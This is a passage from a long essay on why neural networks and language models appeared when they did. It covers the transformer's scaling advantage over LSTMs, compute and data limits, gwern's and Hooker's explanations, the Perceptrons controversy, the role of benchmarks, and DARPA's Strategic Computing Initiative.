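| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adam-type training instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44 |
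| A newer squashing formula | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the step size | under 1.05 |

Restoring four of the older choices at once reduced training efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part performs worse in a modern design than in its original one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car.

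Since these refinements explained so little, the researchers examined the effect of scale. They trained transformers with up to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the step size for each design. They then fitted curves of the form *L* = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−*α*), where *C* is the training compute and *L* is the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity). The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A larger *α* means the model improves faster as compute grows. The fitted *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the version with older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

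The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. To match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times. Extending the curves to 2023 and combining them with some estimates from other papers gives a total gain in compute efficiency of 3,360 times, of which the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352.

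These extrapolations are shaky. Gundlach and colleagues gave the total as 6,930 in the version for a 2026 conference and have since roughly halved it. If the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves are made to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large it is in any large run.

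### A transformer in 1995

The next table estimates how much of an advantage the transformer would have had over an LSTM if a researcher in the 1990s had known about it. The estimates use the published curves and assume a month of training on various machines at the speeds used above.

| Machine | FLOP in 30 days | Gain over an LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun's typical workstation, 1990s | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 1.3 |
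| Numerical Wind Tunnel, 1993 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 19 |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 160 |

The workstation figure lies far below anything Gundlach and colleagues measured, so the true value might be somewhat more or less than 1. But it suggests that a researcher with an ordinary computer would have seen hardly any benefit. Processing all positions at once wouldn't have helped much on a machine with one processor, either. Such a researcher might reasonably have set the transformer aside as a complicated method that worked about as well as simpler ones.

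The advantage would have been obvious if anyone had run both designs on the Numerical Wind Tunnel. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that limits on computing can prevent people from discovering an improvement as well as from using it. They suggest that some methods might do worse than their rivals at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers who ran only small experiments would reject them.

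The comparison with the LSTM is also a little artificial, because the LSTM appeared only in 1997. A transformer in 1995 would have had to beat n-gram tables, which took little computation to build and worked well with the text available.

A researcher given the transformer design years before 2018 would also have needed the right training settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using plain gradient descent with more than 128 examples per update. With settings from a recent paper, plain gradient descent was only 1.67 times less efficient than Adam. Without those settings, the researcher could easily have concluded that the design didn't work.

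### Enlarging the network of 2003

The transformer may not have been the only way to build a much better language model. In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2021), Sun and Iyyer added modern methods to Bengio's network, including residual connections, dropout and Adam. They also widened its window from five words to 15 and added a summary of the text before that window. They tested it on WikiText-103, about 100 million words from Wikipedia.

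| Version | Weights | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 2003 design | 32 million | 216.0 |
| The 2003 design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 |
| Modern methods, one layer | 123 million | 52.8 |
| Modern methods, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 |
| 16 layers, without residual connections | 148 million | 660.0 |
| 16 layers, plain gradient descent instead of Adam | 148 million | 418.5 |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 |

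Sun and Iyyer's modernised version of the 2003 network closed most of the performance gap between the original design and the transformer, without using attention. Making the network larger without other changes helped much less. Adding layers helped only alongside methods that make deep networks trainable, such as residual connections, without which the deep network was three times worse than the original. When both designs were limited to fewer than 20 words of context, the older one beat the transformer.

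The modernised network handled long texts poorly. On a test where the last word of a passage is predictable only from much earlier sentences, it got 0.4 percent of the words right, while the transformer got 30.6 percent. On ordinary passages, the scores were 30.5 and 35.8 percent. A model like this could have improved speech recognition or translation, which depend mostly on nearby words, but it could not have kept track of a story.

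Sun and Iyyer trained their improved version of the 2003 neural language model for 32 hours on four GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. If the cards ran at a third of their top speed, the training took about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the supercomputer ASCI Red could have done in two weeks to two months. This is probably the strongest case for an avoidable delay in language modeling. By 2003 the original model had been published and a supercomputer could have trained a far better version, but researchers lacked a handful of general methods for training deep networks. Still, nobody without a national laboratory's machine could have tried many versions.

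### Was there enough text?

One of dynomight's readers thought the 40 GB of text might have been out of reach in 2005. It came from over 8 million documents and contained around 7 billion words.

Building a transformer language model in 1995 would have been very difficult. The British National Corpus, completed the year before, contained 100 million words, which was about enough for the network Sun and Iyyer enlarged but less than a fiftieth of what GPT-2 used. *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* cites a 1996 language model that used 38 million words from the Wall Street Journal. A newspaper group or a publisher could have supplied more text, but someone would have had to negotiate for it.

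The web provided enough text within a few years. By 1998, Google's prototype at Stanford University had downloaded 24 million pages, about 148 GB including formatting code. If a third of that was readable text, it already exceeded the 40 GB used to train GPT-2. In 2001, Google acquired an archive of more than 500 million messages from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. These would have totaled 40 GB even if they averaged only 80 characters each.

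By 2005 there was plenty of text to train on. In 2006 Google published counts of word combinations from about a trillion words of web pages, well over a hundred times as many words as GPT-2 was trained on.

The quality of the text available around 2000 is harder to judge. OpenAI selected pages by taking links that Reddit users had voted for, and Reddit opened only in 2005. But by 1998 a search engine was already ranking pages by how many others linked to them, which could have served as a similar filter. It might have worked less well, and the early web was full of lists, menus and repeated pages. The selected educational text behind nanochat's savings would have been much harder to assemble in 2000.

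The supply of text limited transformer language models in 1995, but by 2000 the limit was computing power. A small research group might still have struggled to get enough text, but a search company in 2005 had it on its own disks.

### What if nobody had invented the transformer?

In a 2021 debate on an online forum, one participant argued that not much would have happened without the transformer. He said OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a giant recurrent network without success, and the field would have stayed with networks of under 100 million weights, the size at which recurrent networks seemed to flounder in a graph the participants were discussing. He thought this was evident because no better recurrent network had turned up.

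His opponent replied that nobody can observe an alternative history, because it depends on what other researchers would have done instead. If the transformer had not attracted them, some would have worked on its rivals. He also asked what exactly was supposed to be missing from that history. Attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs by 2017, so anyone imagining a world without the transformer would need to explain why nobody took the next step. In a related discussion, another participant pointed out that a December 2017 paper had found steady improvement with scale in LSTM language models too.

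The MIT curves suggest that an LSTM trained with as much compute as GPT-2 would have had a perplexity of about 32, compared with GPT-2's 18. To match GPT-2, it would have needed roughly 600 times as much compute, or around 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, an LSTM could have matched GPT-2 four or five years later.

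That estimate is probably too favorable to the LSTM. It extends a curve from networks of at most 20.5 million weights to runs millions of times larger, and in the forum's graph the LSTM starts to flounder at about 100 million. It is also harder to spread one text over many chips with an LSTM than with a transformer. Computing budgets grew so quickly partly because spending more on transformers kept improving the results. With weaker results, companies might well have stopped paying for larger runs long before the LSTM caught up.

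If the Google researchers had missed the transformer, somebody else would probably have found something similar within a few years. Attention had been introduced for translation only three years earlier, and several groups were already looking for ways to do without recurrence.

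## Could the right methods have been found without cheap computing?

By 2003 a supercomputer could have trained a much better language model than anyone had, if its programmers had known a few more methods. gwern thinks nobody could have found those methods that early, because the search took a long series of failed runs, which nobody would fund at supercomputer prices. He also argues that while computing is scarce, general methods such as neural networks lose to methods with human knowledge built in, which then attract the researchers and money. Little changes until a run costs almost nothing, so he sees no alternate history in which deep learning arrives decades earlier.

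The Bunyip cluster in Australia offers the best direct evidence that researchers needed failed attempts to find the right methods. In 2000 its owners trained one large network with slightly more computation than a successful Swiss network used in 2011, but it still got a third of its characters wrong. They had enough computing power for one big run but lacked the methods and data to use it well.

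gwern, whose full pen name is Gwern Branwen, adds detail in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024). A small difference in settings can decide whether a network learns at all, so someone who can afford only a few runs will usually see them fail and move on. Published papers hide this, he says, because they present discoveries as the product of insight. His saddest example is residual connections, which by his dating were in print in 1988. They worked, but on networks too small to be useful, and the field forgot them until 2015.

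That example slightly weakens his argument. If the cost of running experiments had been the only obstacle, someone should have tried the 1988 idea again once experiments became cheap, but by then it had been forgotten.

### Why hand-built methods kept winning

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, describes the same pattern over a longer period in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that building human knowledge into a program always helps at first, but the gains level off and a method that can use more computation eventually overtakes it. In his view, researchers keep making the mistake of relying on human knowledge because they work as if their computers will never get faster. In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

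gwern calls the other side of this the "sweet shortcut". With a weak computer and little data, a researcher can nearly always get a better result by building in what she already knows. Nobody can tell which method would win on a much faster machine, because there isn't one to try it on. ALVINN fits this account, since Pomerleau replaced it with a hand-written program. So does the transformer, which would have shown hardly any advantage on a 1990s workstation.

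The account fits the 1990s less well. The support vector machine, which displaced neural networks in much of the field, is also a general learning method, though vision researchers gave it hand-designed features. One of Sutton's examples suggests that general methods could sometimes succeed before computing was cheap. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed far more computation but still won on the computers of the time.

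### A hundred failures on a fixed budget

An example with invented dollar amounts and numbers of trials shows how long the search might take. A laboratory has $20,000 a year to spend on computing. One full-sized training run costs $2 million in 1990, and the price falls tenfold every five years, as in Schmidhuber's rule of thumb.

The laboratory can afford its first run in 2000, when the price falls to $20,000. By 2005 it can afford ten a year, and it completes its hundredth in 2008. If it takes a hundred runs to find the right method, the search lasts eight years, whereas a laboratory that already knew the method would have needed only the run in 2000.

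| Yearly budget | Trials needed | First trial | Last trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 100 full-sized | 2000 | 2008 |
| $20,000 | 1,000 full-sized | 2000 | 2013 |
| $20,000 | 100, each at a tenth of the full cost | 1995 | 2003 |
| $200,000 | 100 full-sized | 1995 | 2003 |
| $2 million | 100 full-sized | 1990 | 1998 |

Needing ten times as many trials adds only five years, because the price of computing keeps falling. The search alone would take 25 years only if the laboratory had to run about 270,000 trials. But a sponsor who paid a hundred times as much would bring success forward by a decade. So gwern's conclusion depends less on the number of failures than on his claim that no such sponsor would have come forward.

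### Gold Island

dynomight explains the missing sponsor with a parable. The Romans never explored the Atlantic, because they had no reason to think there was anything in it. But suppose that after destroying Carthage they had found a chest of gold in a basement, with a label saying that it came from an island somewhere in that ocean. They might well have learned to build better ships and gone looking. In 2000 nobody had found a chest that pointed to large language models.

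In dynomight's thought experiment, the rebuilt society has one sentence about 10²¹ FLOP but knows nothing about transformers, the Adam training method or how to split text into tokens. The sentence might lead it to build a large machine for the purpose, but it would still have to find workable methods by trial and error. A full-sized run would take 41 days on its version of BlueGene/L, so a hundred runs, one after another, would take more than eleven years. If it started in November 2005, it would finish in early 2017, about two years before GPT-2.

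It could do better by testing most ideas on small models. The sentence would help here too, because researchers who know that the large version works won't give up when the small one produces nonsense. So dynomight's guess that they would succeed earlier than we did seems reasonable, though perhaps by years rather than decades.

gwern seems to accept much of this. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) he quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about the atomic bomb that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer". dynomight draws a similar lesson for AI companies: keeping a system's details secret does little good once the company has shown the public what it can do.

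In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that computers would match human abilities once they had enough processing power, an amount he estimated from the size of the brain. The writer gwern read him in the mid-2000s and thought it ludicrous that a big enough computer would lead to the right algorithm. AlexNet made him wonder whether Moravec was right, and GPT-3 convinced him in 2020. "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come," he wrote that year.

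### The wrong kind of machine

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* gives luck a larger part. It argues that an idea wins when it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. One idea that lost was Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a programmable computer. He had trouble making parts precise enough to build it, and other people had to rediscover his main ideas a century later.

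Hooker thinks neural networks were also held back by the hardware and software of their time. In the 1980s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited handwritten logic but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Several of the period's specialised machines, including the Connection Machine of 1985, were also better suited to logic programs. Chips for neural networks existed, but without a consumer market they were too expensive to keep improving. GPUs later made it possible to train networks with far less hardware. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could pick out cats. A year later another group did the same task with four GPUs and two processor cores.

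If the timing depended on a chip made for video games, a different games industry could have changed the date, which contradicts gwern's claim that things could not have gone any other way. Foresight mattered as well as chance. Understanding AI credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with seeing early that graphics chips had other uses, and many people were sceptical when the company acted on this.

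Hooker goes too far, however, when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks of many layers on ordinary processors. With carefully written software, Bunyip's Pentiums trained their network at about three quarters of the best speed the program could reach. That network had only one hidden layer, but the same multiplications account for most of the computation in deeper ones. Poorly suited hardware made each run slower and more expensive, and GPUs mattered largely because they made failed runs cheap. This brings Hooker's explanation closer to gwern's.

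She also concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Present-day cases are easier to check. Capsule networks, for example, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that now dominate the field. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models, that hardware built for transformers could lead people to neglect other designs that might be better in the long run.

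### Who was given supercomputers?

Moravec made gwern's point about funding before anyone knew how AI would develop. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to imitate one human when millions of real ones were available, and argued that AI would have to wait for cheaper machines.

He had some history to support this. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, yet the typical AI program had about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout. AI researchers started on the largest computers of the 1950s, then moved to machines costing a few million dollars, and by the mid-1980s to $10,000 workstations. Falling prices gave more researchers a computer of their own without making any one program faster. In 1990 a supercomputer was roughly a thousand times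 as fast as the machine a typical AI program ran on. By Schmidhuber's rule, paying for one would have put researchers fifteen years ahead in computing power.

Other speculative work did get the big machines. Moravec lists computer chess, which IBM, AT&T, Cray and others sponsored for publicity, as well as oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where the returns were high. In December 1999, IBM announced a five-year, $100 million "exploratory" project to build a computer called Blue Gene, which would first be used to model how proteins fold (Peterson 1999, *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*). BlueGene/L, the machine in dynomight's calculation, came out of that project. So sponsors would pay for research with an uncertain result, and gwern's claim about funding is too strong.

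Chess researchers, though, could show a sponsor roughly how much a faster computer would improve their programs. According to Moravec, the best programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. By contrast, gwern can't remember seeing a graph that should have persuaded him to believe in neural networks.

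At least one early result suggested that larger networks would work better. In 1999 Ellis and Morgan reported that their speech recogniser kept improving as they enlarged the network and its training data together. But they tested only one design on one task, which is much weaker evidence than forty years of chess ratings. Their result might have justified a run ten times larger, but hardly a new supercomputer.

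### How many failures did AlexNet take?

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. This is what we would expect from gwern's argument, although it seems to refute the idea that discovery needed great computing resources. The breakthrough came when computing was cheap enough for a student to experiment and fail at home. Krizhevsky spent the next year adjusting and retraining the network, having already tried out his program on a much smaller set of pictures.

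The story also gives a rough limit on the number of failures. The final network took five and a half days to train, so the computer could have finished at most 66 runs of that length in a year. ASCI Red, the fastest machine of 1997, could have done the arithmetic for 66 runs in between nine months and three years. That is a lot of time on a national laboratory's best computer, but not an impossible amount. The estimate leaves out everybody else's failures, including those behind dropout, and assumes somebody had already collected the photographs.

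*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used in two recent families of language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation the experiments in the paper introducing each method used. By these estimates, about half used no more than it took to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost none, in several cases because they perform an existing calculation more efficiently. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods dramatically.

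This is weaker evidence against gwern when the computation is converted into running time on 1990s machines. ASCI Red would have needed at least 24 years to do as much arithmetic as GPT-2's training took. Barnett puts the experiments in the transformer paper at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would have taken ASCI Red eleven months and BlueGene/L about 40 hours. His figures suggest that a few institutions could have run the search in 2005, but almost nobody could have in 1997.

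The real totals were higher, because papers seldom report the runs that failed. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the computing researchers used. The amount they needed could have been lower than his figures, since people with less computing would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Small experiments work better for finding some methods than others. Shifting the training pictures helps even a tiny network that reads digits, so people found it early, but a transformer shows almost no visible advantage at that size.

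### What would count against gwern?

A weakness of gwern's argument is that it could explain almost any date. He doesn't say how cheap a run has to be or how many failures it takes. If neural networks had taken over in 1995, he could have said that failed runs had just become cheap enough. If they still hadn't by 2025, he could have said that failed runs were still too expensive. Moravec's argument is easier to test, because he predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

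We can test the argument by looking for methods that people could have tried a hundred times long before anyone found them. The variational autoencoder of 2013 is a good candidate, since a group with ten of Bunyip's processors could have made a hundred failed attempts at it in about ten weeks in 2000. If researchers ignored such networks until AlexNet had won, their beliefs caused part of the delay, and an earlier demonstration or more sympathetic researchers might have shortened it.

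The two 2007 language models that counted word sequences are another problem for his argument, because someone was already paying for training runs larger than AlexNet's. But the money went to a method that people knew would work.

Old applications for supercomputer time would be a better test. If neural network researchers in the 1990s often got weeks on large machines and produced nothing useful, gwern is probably right about how many failures it took to find the right methods. If they applied and were turned down, he is right about the sponsors. But if they rarely applied, the price of computing may have mattered less than what they thought was worth trying.

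## Did hostility within the field cause the delay?

Researchers judged which ideas were worth trying partly by their colleagues' opinions. In the popular story, the field turned against neural networks because of one book, *Perceptrons*, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published in 1969. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) names scientific rivalry as a key reason it took nearly half a century to get from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron to powerful AI.

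Minsky and Rosenblatt were rivals. They had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and people who saw them argue at conferences around 1960 remembered it as a great spectator sport. Press coverage made the rivalry worse. In 1958 a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran collected these stories and interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991).

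### What Minsky and Papert proved

The machine they analysed had a grid of on-off inputs, called a retina. The inputs fed a layer of "association units" through fixed connections, and these fed an output unit through learned weights. Rosenblatt's Mark I had a retina of 400 points and 512 association units, each of which took input from at most 40 points.

Minsky and Papert thought a perceptron was interesting only if each association unit did something simple, such as responding to a small part of the picture. They proved that this restriction rules out some tasks. To tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, at least one unit has to be connected to the whole retina. To tell whether a figure is in one piece on a retina of 100 by 100 points, the machine needs units that are each connected to many hundreds of points.

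The proof about connected figures is short if each unit receives input from only a small circle. It uses a long figure in separate pieces, with its ends too far apart for any unit to cover both. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in pieces.

The machine outputs "connected" when the output unit's total is above zero. Let the total for the original figure be *s*, which must be zero or less. If changing the left end adds *a* and changing the right end adds *b*, the machine classifies the two connected figures correctly only if *s* + *a* > 0 and *s* + *b* > 0. Both *a* and *b* must then be positive, so changing both ends gives an even higher total, *s* + *a* + *b*, and the machine wrongly outputs "connected". This is true for any weights, so training cannot prevent the error.

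The proofs cover machines with one layer of learned weights. Adding a hidden unit solves the simplest case that these machines can't handle, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 0.5, the output also comes on when both inputs are on. A hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on, and feeds the output with a weight of −2, corrects this. Researchers knew about such units by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins recommended them in a review and wrote that nobody had a general way to train them.

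Minsky and Papert wrote only a few sentences about networks with several learned layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

### Why the critics won

Olazaran argues that the proofs left plenty of room for disagreement. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are also bad at the tasks used in the proofs. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* shows one connected and one unconnected pattern that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so he had little reason to worry if his machines failed at tasks that people fail at too. Bernard Widrow, who ran a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that the book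 was good mathematics about machines much simpler than the ones his group was working on.

Most of the field nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran thinks this reading prevailed because it suited symbolic AI researchers, who by then had the money and the best access to computers. He cites an estimate that the Defense Department, mainly through ARPA (now DARPA), supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Most of that money went to a few favoured centres. Rosenblatt's main sponsor was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions.

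Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, partly because he and Minsky thought research on neural networks was wasting money and effort. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had already left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, in 1963 because they found the approach's progress "barely discernible".

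In *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert), Papert later said both camps had made the same mistake of thinking that a shared mechanism could explain every system that used it.

Olazaran has good evidence of hostility, but his method stops him from weighing it against technical failure. He starts from a school of sociology which holds that scientists decide what counts as technically superior by settling a controversy, so superiority can't explain why one side won. He therefore can't conclude that perceptrons lost because they didn't work well enough, though several of his interviewees came close to saying so.

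### The groups that gave up before 1969

Widrow's group spent years looking for a way to train more than one layer, without success. He said that this failure, if anything, was why he stopped working on neural networks. Around 1965 he turned to antennas that learn to ignore a jamming signal. The learning rule that he and his student Marcian Hoff had invented for neural networks worked well there, and engineers later used it in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines.

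The Stanford Research Institute's group, which built the 1962 learning machine with magnetic cores, couldn't train several layers either. Nils Nilsson, one of its leading members, thought the group had gone about as far as it could. When its funding ran out in 1966, the group switched to symbolic AI and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

Rosenblatt carried on, but he was well aware of the problems. His 1962 book lists fifteen, including how to train the earlier layers and how to separate a figure from its background, which is closely related to the connectedness problem that Minsky and Papert later analysed. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before Minsky and Papert's book came out. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the perceptron at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless. Rosenblatt, the approach's best-known advocate,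 died in a boating accident in 1971.

Hostility may have contributed to these decisions. Minsky had been making his arguments since the late 1950s, and he occasionally consulted for the Stanford Research Institute. The institute's neural network group also had no computer for simulations until 1964, while symbolic researchers at ARPA's favoured centres had privileged access to computers.

Yuxi Liu, who compiled *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (2024), has also written an essay on the controversy that revises the popular story. He dates the campaign against perceptrons to about 1965 and argues that the approach died because of technical limits to making networks larger, then revived in the 1980s when backpropagation removed them. Minsky gave Olazaran a similar date. By 1965, he said, people were worried that the machines weren't going anywhere, and that was when he and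 Papert tried to work out what was possible. (Olazaran himself puts the start of their project in 1963.)

This fits the interviews better than the popular story, since two of the three main groups had given up before the book appeared. Hostility probably did more harm afterwards, by discouraging people from looking for the missing training method. In 1981 Minsky boasted that the book was so thorough that no other significant paper on the subject appeared for ten years. Stephen Grossberg, who studied neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered indifference and "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

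By a rough estimate, the Bell Labs digit reader might have arrived around five years earlier in a friendlier field. Schmidhuber dates the publication of backpropagation to 1970, so suppose that such a field had been using it by the late 1970s. The digit reader took three days to train in 1989. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, the same training run would have taken about a month in 1984 and 300 days in 1979 on the same budget. AlexNet would still have had to wait for faster machines and enough photographs to train on.

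### Japan and the Soviet Union

If the American dispute caused most of the delay, researchers working far from it should have got much further. Three of them made important advances, according to Schmidhuber's history.

| Researcher | What he did | What was still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexey Ivakhnenko, Soviet Union | Built networks one layer at a time from 1965, and described one with eight layers in 1971 | A way to adjust all the layers together |
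| Shun-ichi Amari, Japan | Proposed training several layers together in 1967, and tested it with a student on a small network | Enough computing power for a large network |
| Kunihiko Fukushima, Japan | Used rectified units in 1969 and designed a deep convolutional network in 1979 | Backpropagation, since his network used a different learning rule |

These results suggest that the hostility did hold American researchers back somewhat. While Widrow's group was giving up on training several layers, Ivakhnenko was already doing it. By 1979 the three men had between them published many of the main ideas behind AlexNet.

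But none of this work started a boom. Ivakhnenko's method remained popular in Eastern Europe for decades without leading to anything like AlexNet. Fukushima's design needed a better training method, and by 1989 LeCun's group at Bell Labs had combined convolution with backpropagation. Even then, the next big step, to photographs, took more than twenty years.

The comparison is imperfect. Soviet researchers had worse computers than Americans did, and the Japanese researchers read American journals, so they weren't fully isolated from American opinion. The three might also have achieved more if they had worked in one department instead of two countries. Still, if hostility had been the main obstacle, at least one of them should have produced a system clearly better than its rivals at something people wanted.

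### Rejections in the 1990s and 2000s

By the mid-1990s neural networks were fairly respectable again, at least as something to teach. Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that two of the seven members of Manchester University's AI group worked on neural networks, which soon became part of its ordinary second-year courses. Researchers also had their own conference from 1987, so they didn't depend on symbolic AI's journals to publish their work. By the 2010s that conference was much larger than the main American AI conference.

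Prejudice against neural networks persisted in computer vision. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. That objection would apply to any neural network, however well it performed.

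Hostility also affected where researchers could work. According to Haigh, the narrower definition of AI pushed neural networks out of most computer science departments, and the revival happened largely outside the elite AI centres. Rumelhart worked in a psychology department, and Manchester's specialists came from electrical engineering and physics. Hinton is a partial exception because he had a post at Carnegie Mellon, one of the elite centres. He left partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on President Reagan's missile defence programme.

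Two or three years seems a reasonable guess for how long hostility to neural networks delayed AlexNet. By mid-2006, six years before AlexNet, somebody could have collected the photographs, and an ordinary research group could afford the computation. Hostility therefore can't account for more than six years, unless a friendlier field would also have produced the photographs or cheap computing sooner. It probably accounts for fewer, because researchers also had to develop dropout and learn to program graphics chips. The people who advised Li against building ImageNet also caused some of the delay, but their doubts weren't about neural networks.

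Hostility may have delayed speech recognition more. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a system that the company had been developing for over a decade. An earlier invitation might have led to that result sooner, though the Berkeley group had lacked both computing power and data ten years before. Hostility explains very little of the wait for language models after 2012, because neural networks were already fashionable by then.

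### How a public test changes minds

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews and computational analyses of AI research to argue that the habit of ranking methods on shared tests, or benchmarks, created the conditions for deep learning to dominate the field.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a benchmark as a task, a dataset with separate training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. It credits DARPA with having the authority and money to make benchmarks the normal way to evaluate AI, which helped the field move from symbolic AI to machine learning. Individual researchers also helped spread the format. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a graduate student, David Aha, compiled a collection of datasets that anyone could download, and researchers used them to compare their methods.

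A shared test weakens prejudice because it leaves reviewers less to decide. A reviewer who thinks people should design vision systems by hand can reject a paper for using a neural network. In the ImageNet contest, every team labelled the same test pictures, and the organisers counted the errors by a rule that everyone knew in advance. Teams didn't have to explain how their programs worked. This particularly helped neural networks, because it is hard to explain a program's workings from millions of weights. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts AI with fields that rely on peer review and citations, where agreement emerges gradually and depends on several values at once.

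Rosenblatt and Minsky had few benchmarks to settle their argument. Benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, fell out of use in the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A good benchmark might not have helped Rosenblatt, since his machines had serious trouble recognising the same shape in a new position.

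In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was a lot of stigma around deep learning, and that minds started to change only after striking results on a widely understood benchmark. Without such benchmarks, he thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years and perhaps still wouldn't have happened. That last possibility is hard to believe, because a company doesn't need a benchmark contest to notice that its product has improved. Another of Hinton's students took neural speech recognition to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

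A benchmark record wasn't always enough to persuade researchers. Most vision researchers had taken little notice of LeCun's records at labelling the parts of an image, but AlexNet had a much larger lead on a harder test that more of them cared about. Before AlexNet, benchmarks had often given researchers good reasons to prefer other methods. Support vector machines came close to the best Bell Labs networks at recognising handwritten digits in the 1990s and were easier to use, and they won the first two ImageNet contests.

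Koch and Peterson also think benchmarks have made the field narrower. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their argument that if researchers can publish in the best places only by setting accuracy records, their safest choice is to slightly improve proven methods. Support vector machines and several other approaches faded quickly after about 2014. A benchmark can win support for an unpopular method that already works better than its rivals, but in 1995 neural networks needed support before they had a clear lead.

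## Would different government funding have changed the outcome?

In the 1980s the United States and Japan each spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to build intelligent machines, but very little of it went to neural networks. If a shortage of money held neural networks back, they might have succeeded years earlier had either government spent more of that money on them.

### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

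DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and ended it quietly in June 1993. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the total cost at $1,000,417,775.68. The plan was to improve chips, computers and AI software together until machines could see, hear, speak and reason. The research was meant to serve three military projects: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and software for planning battles.

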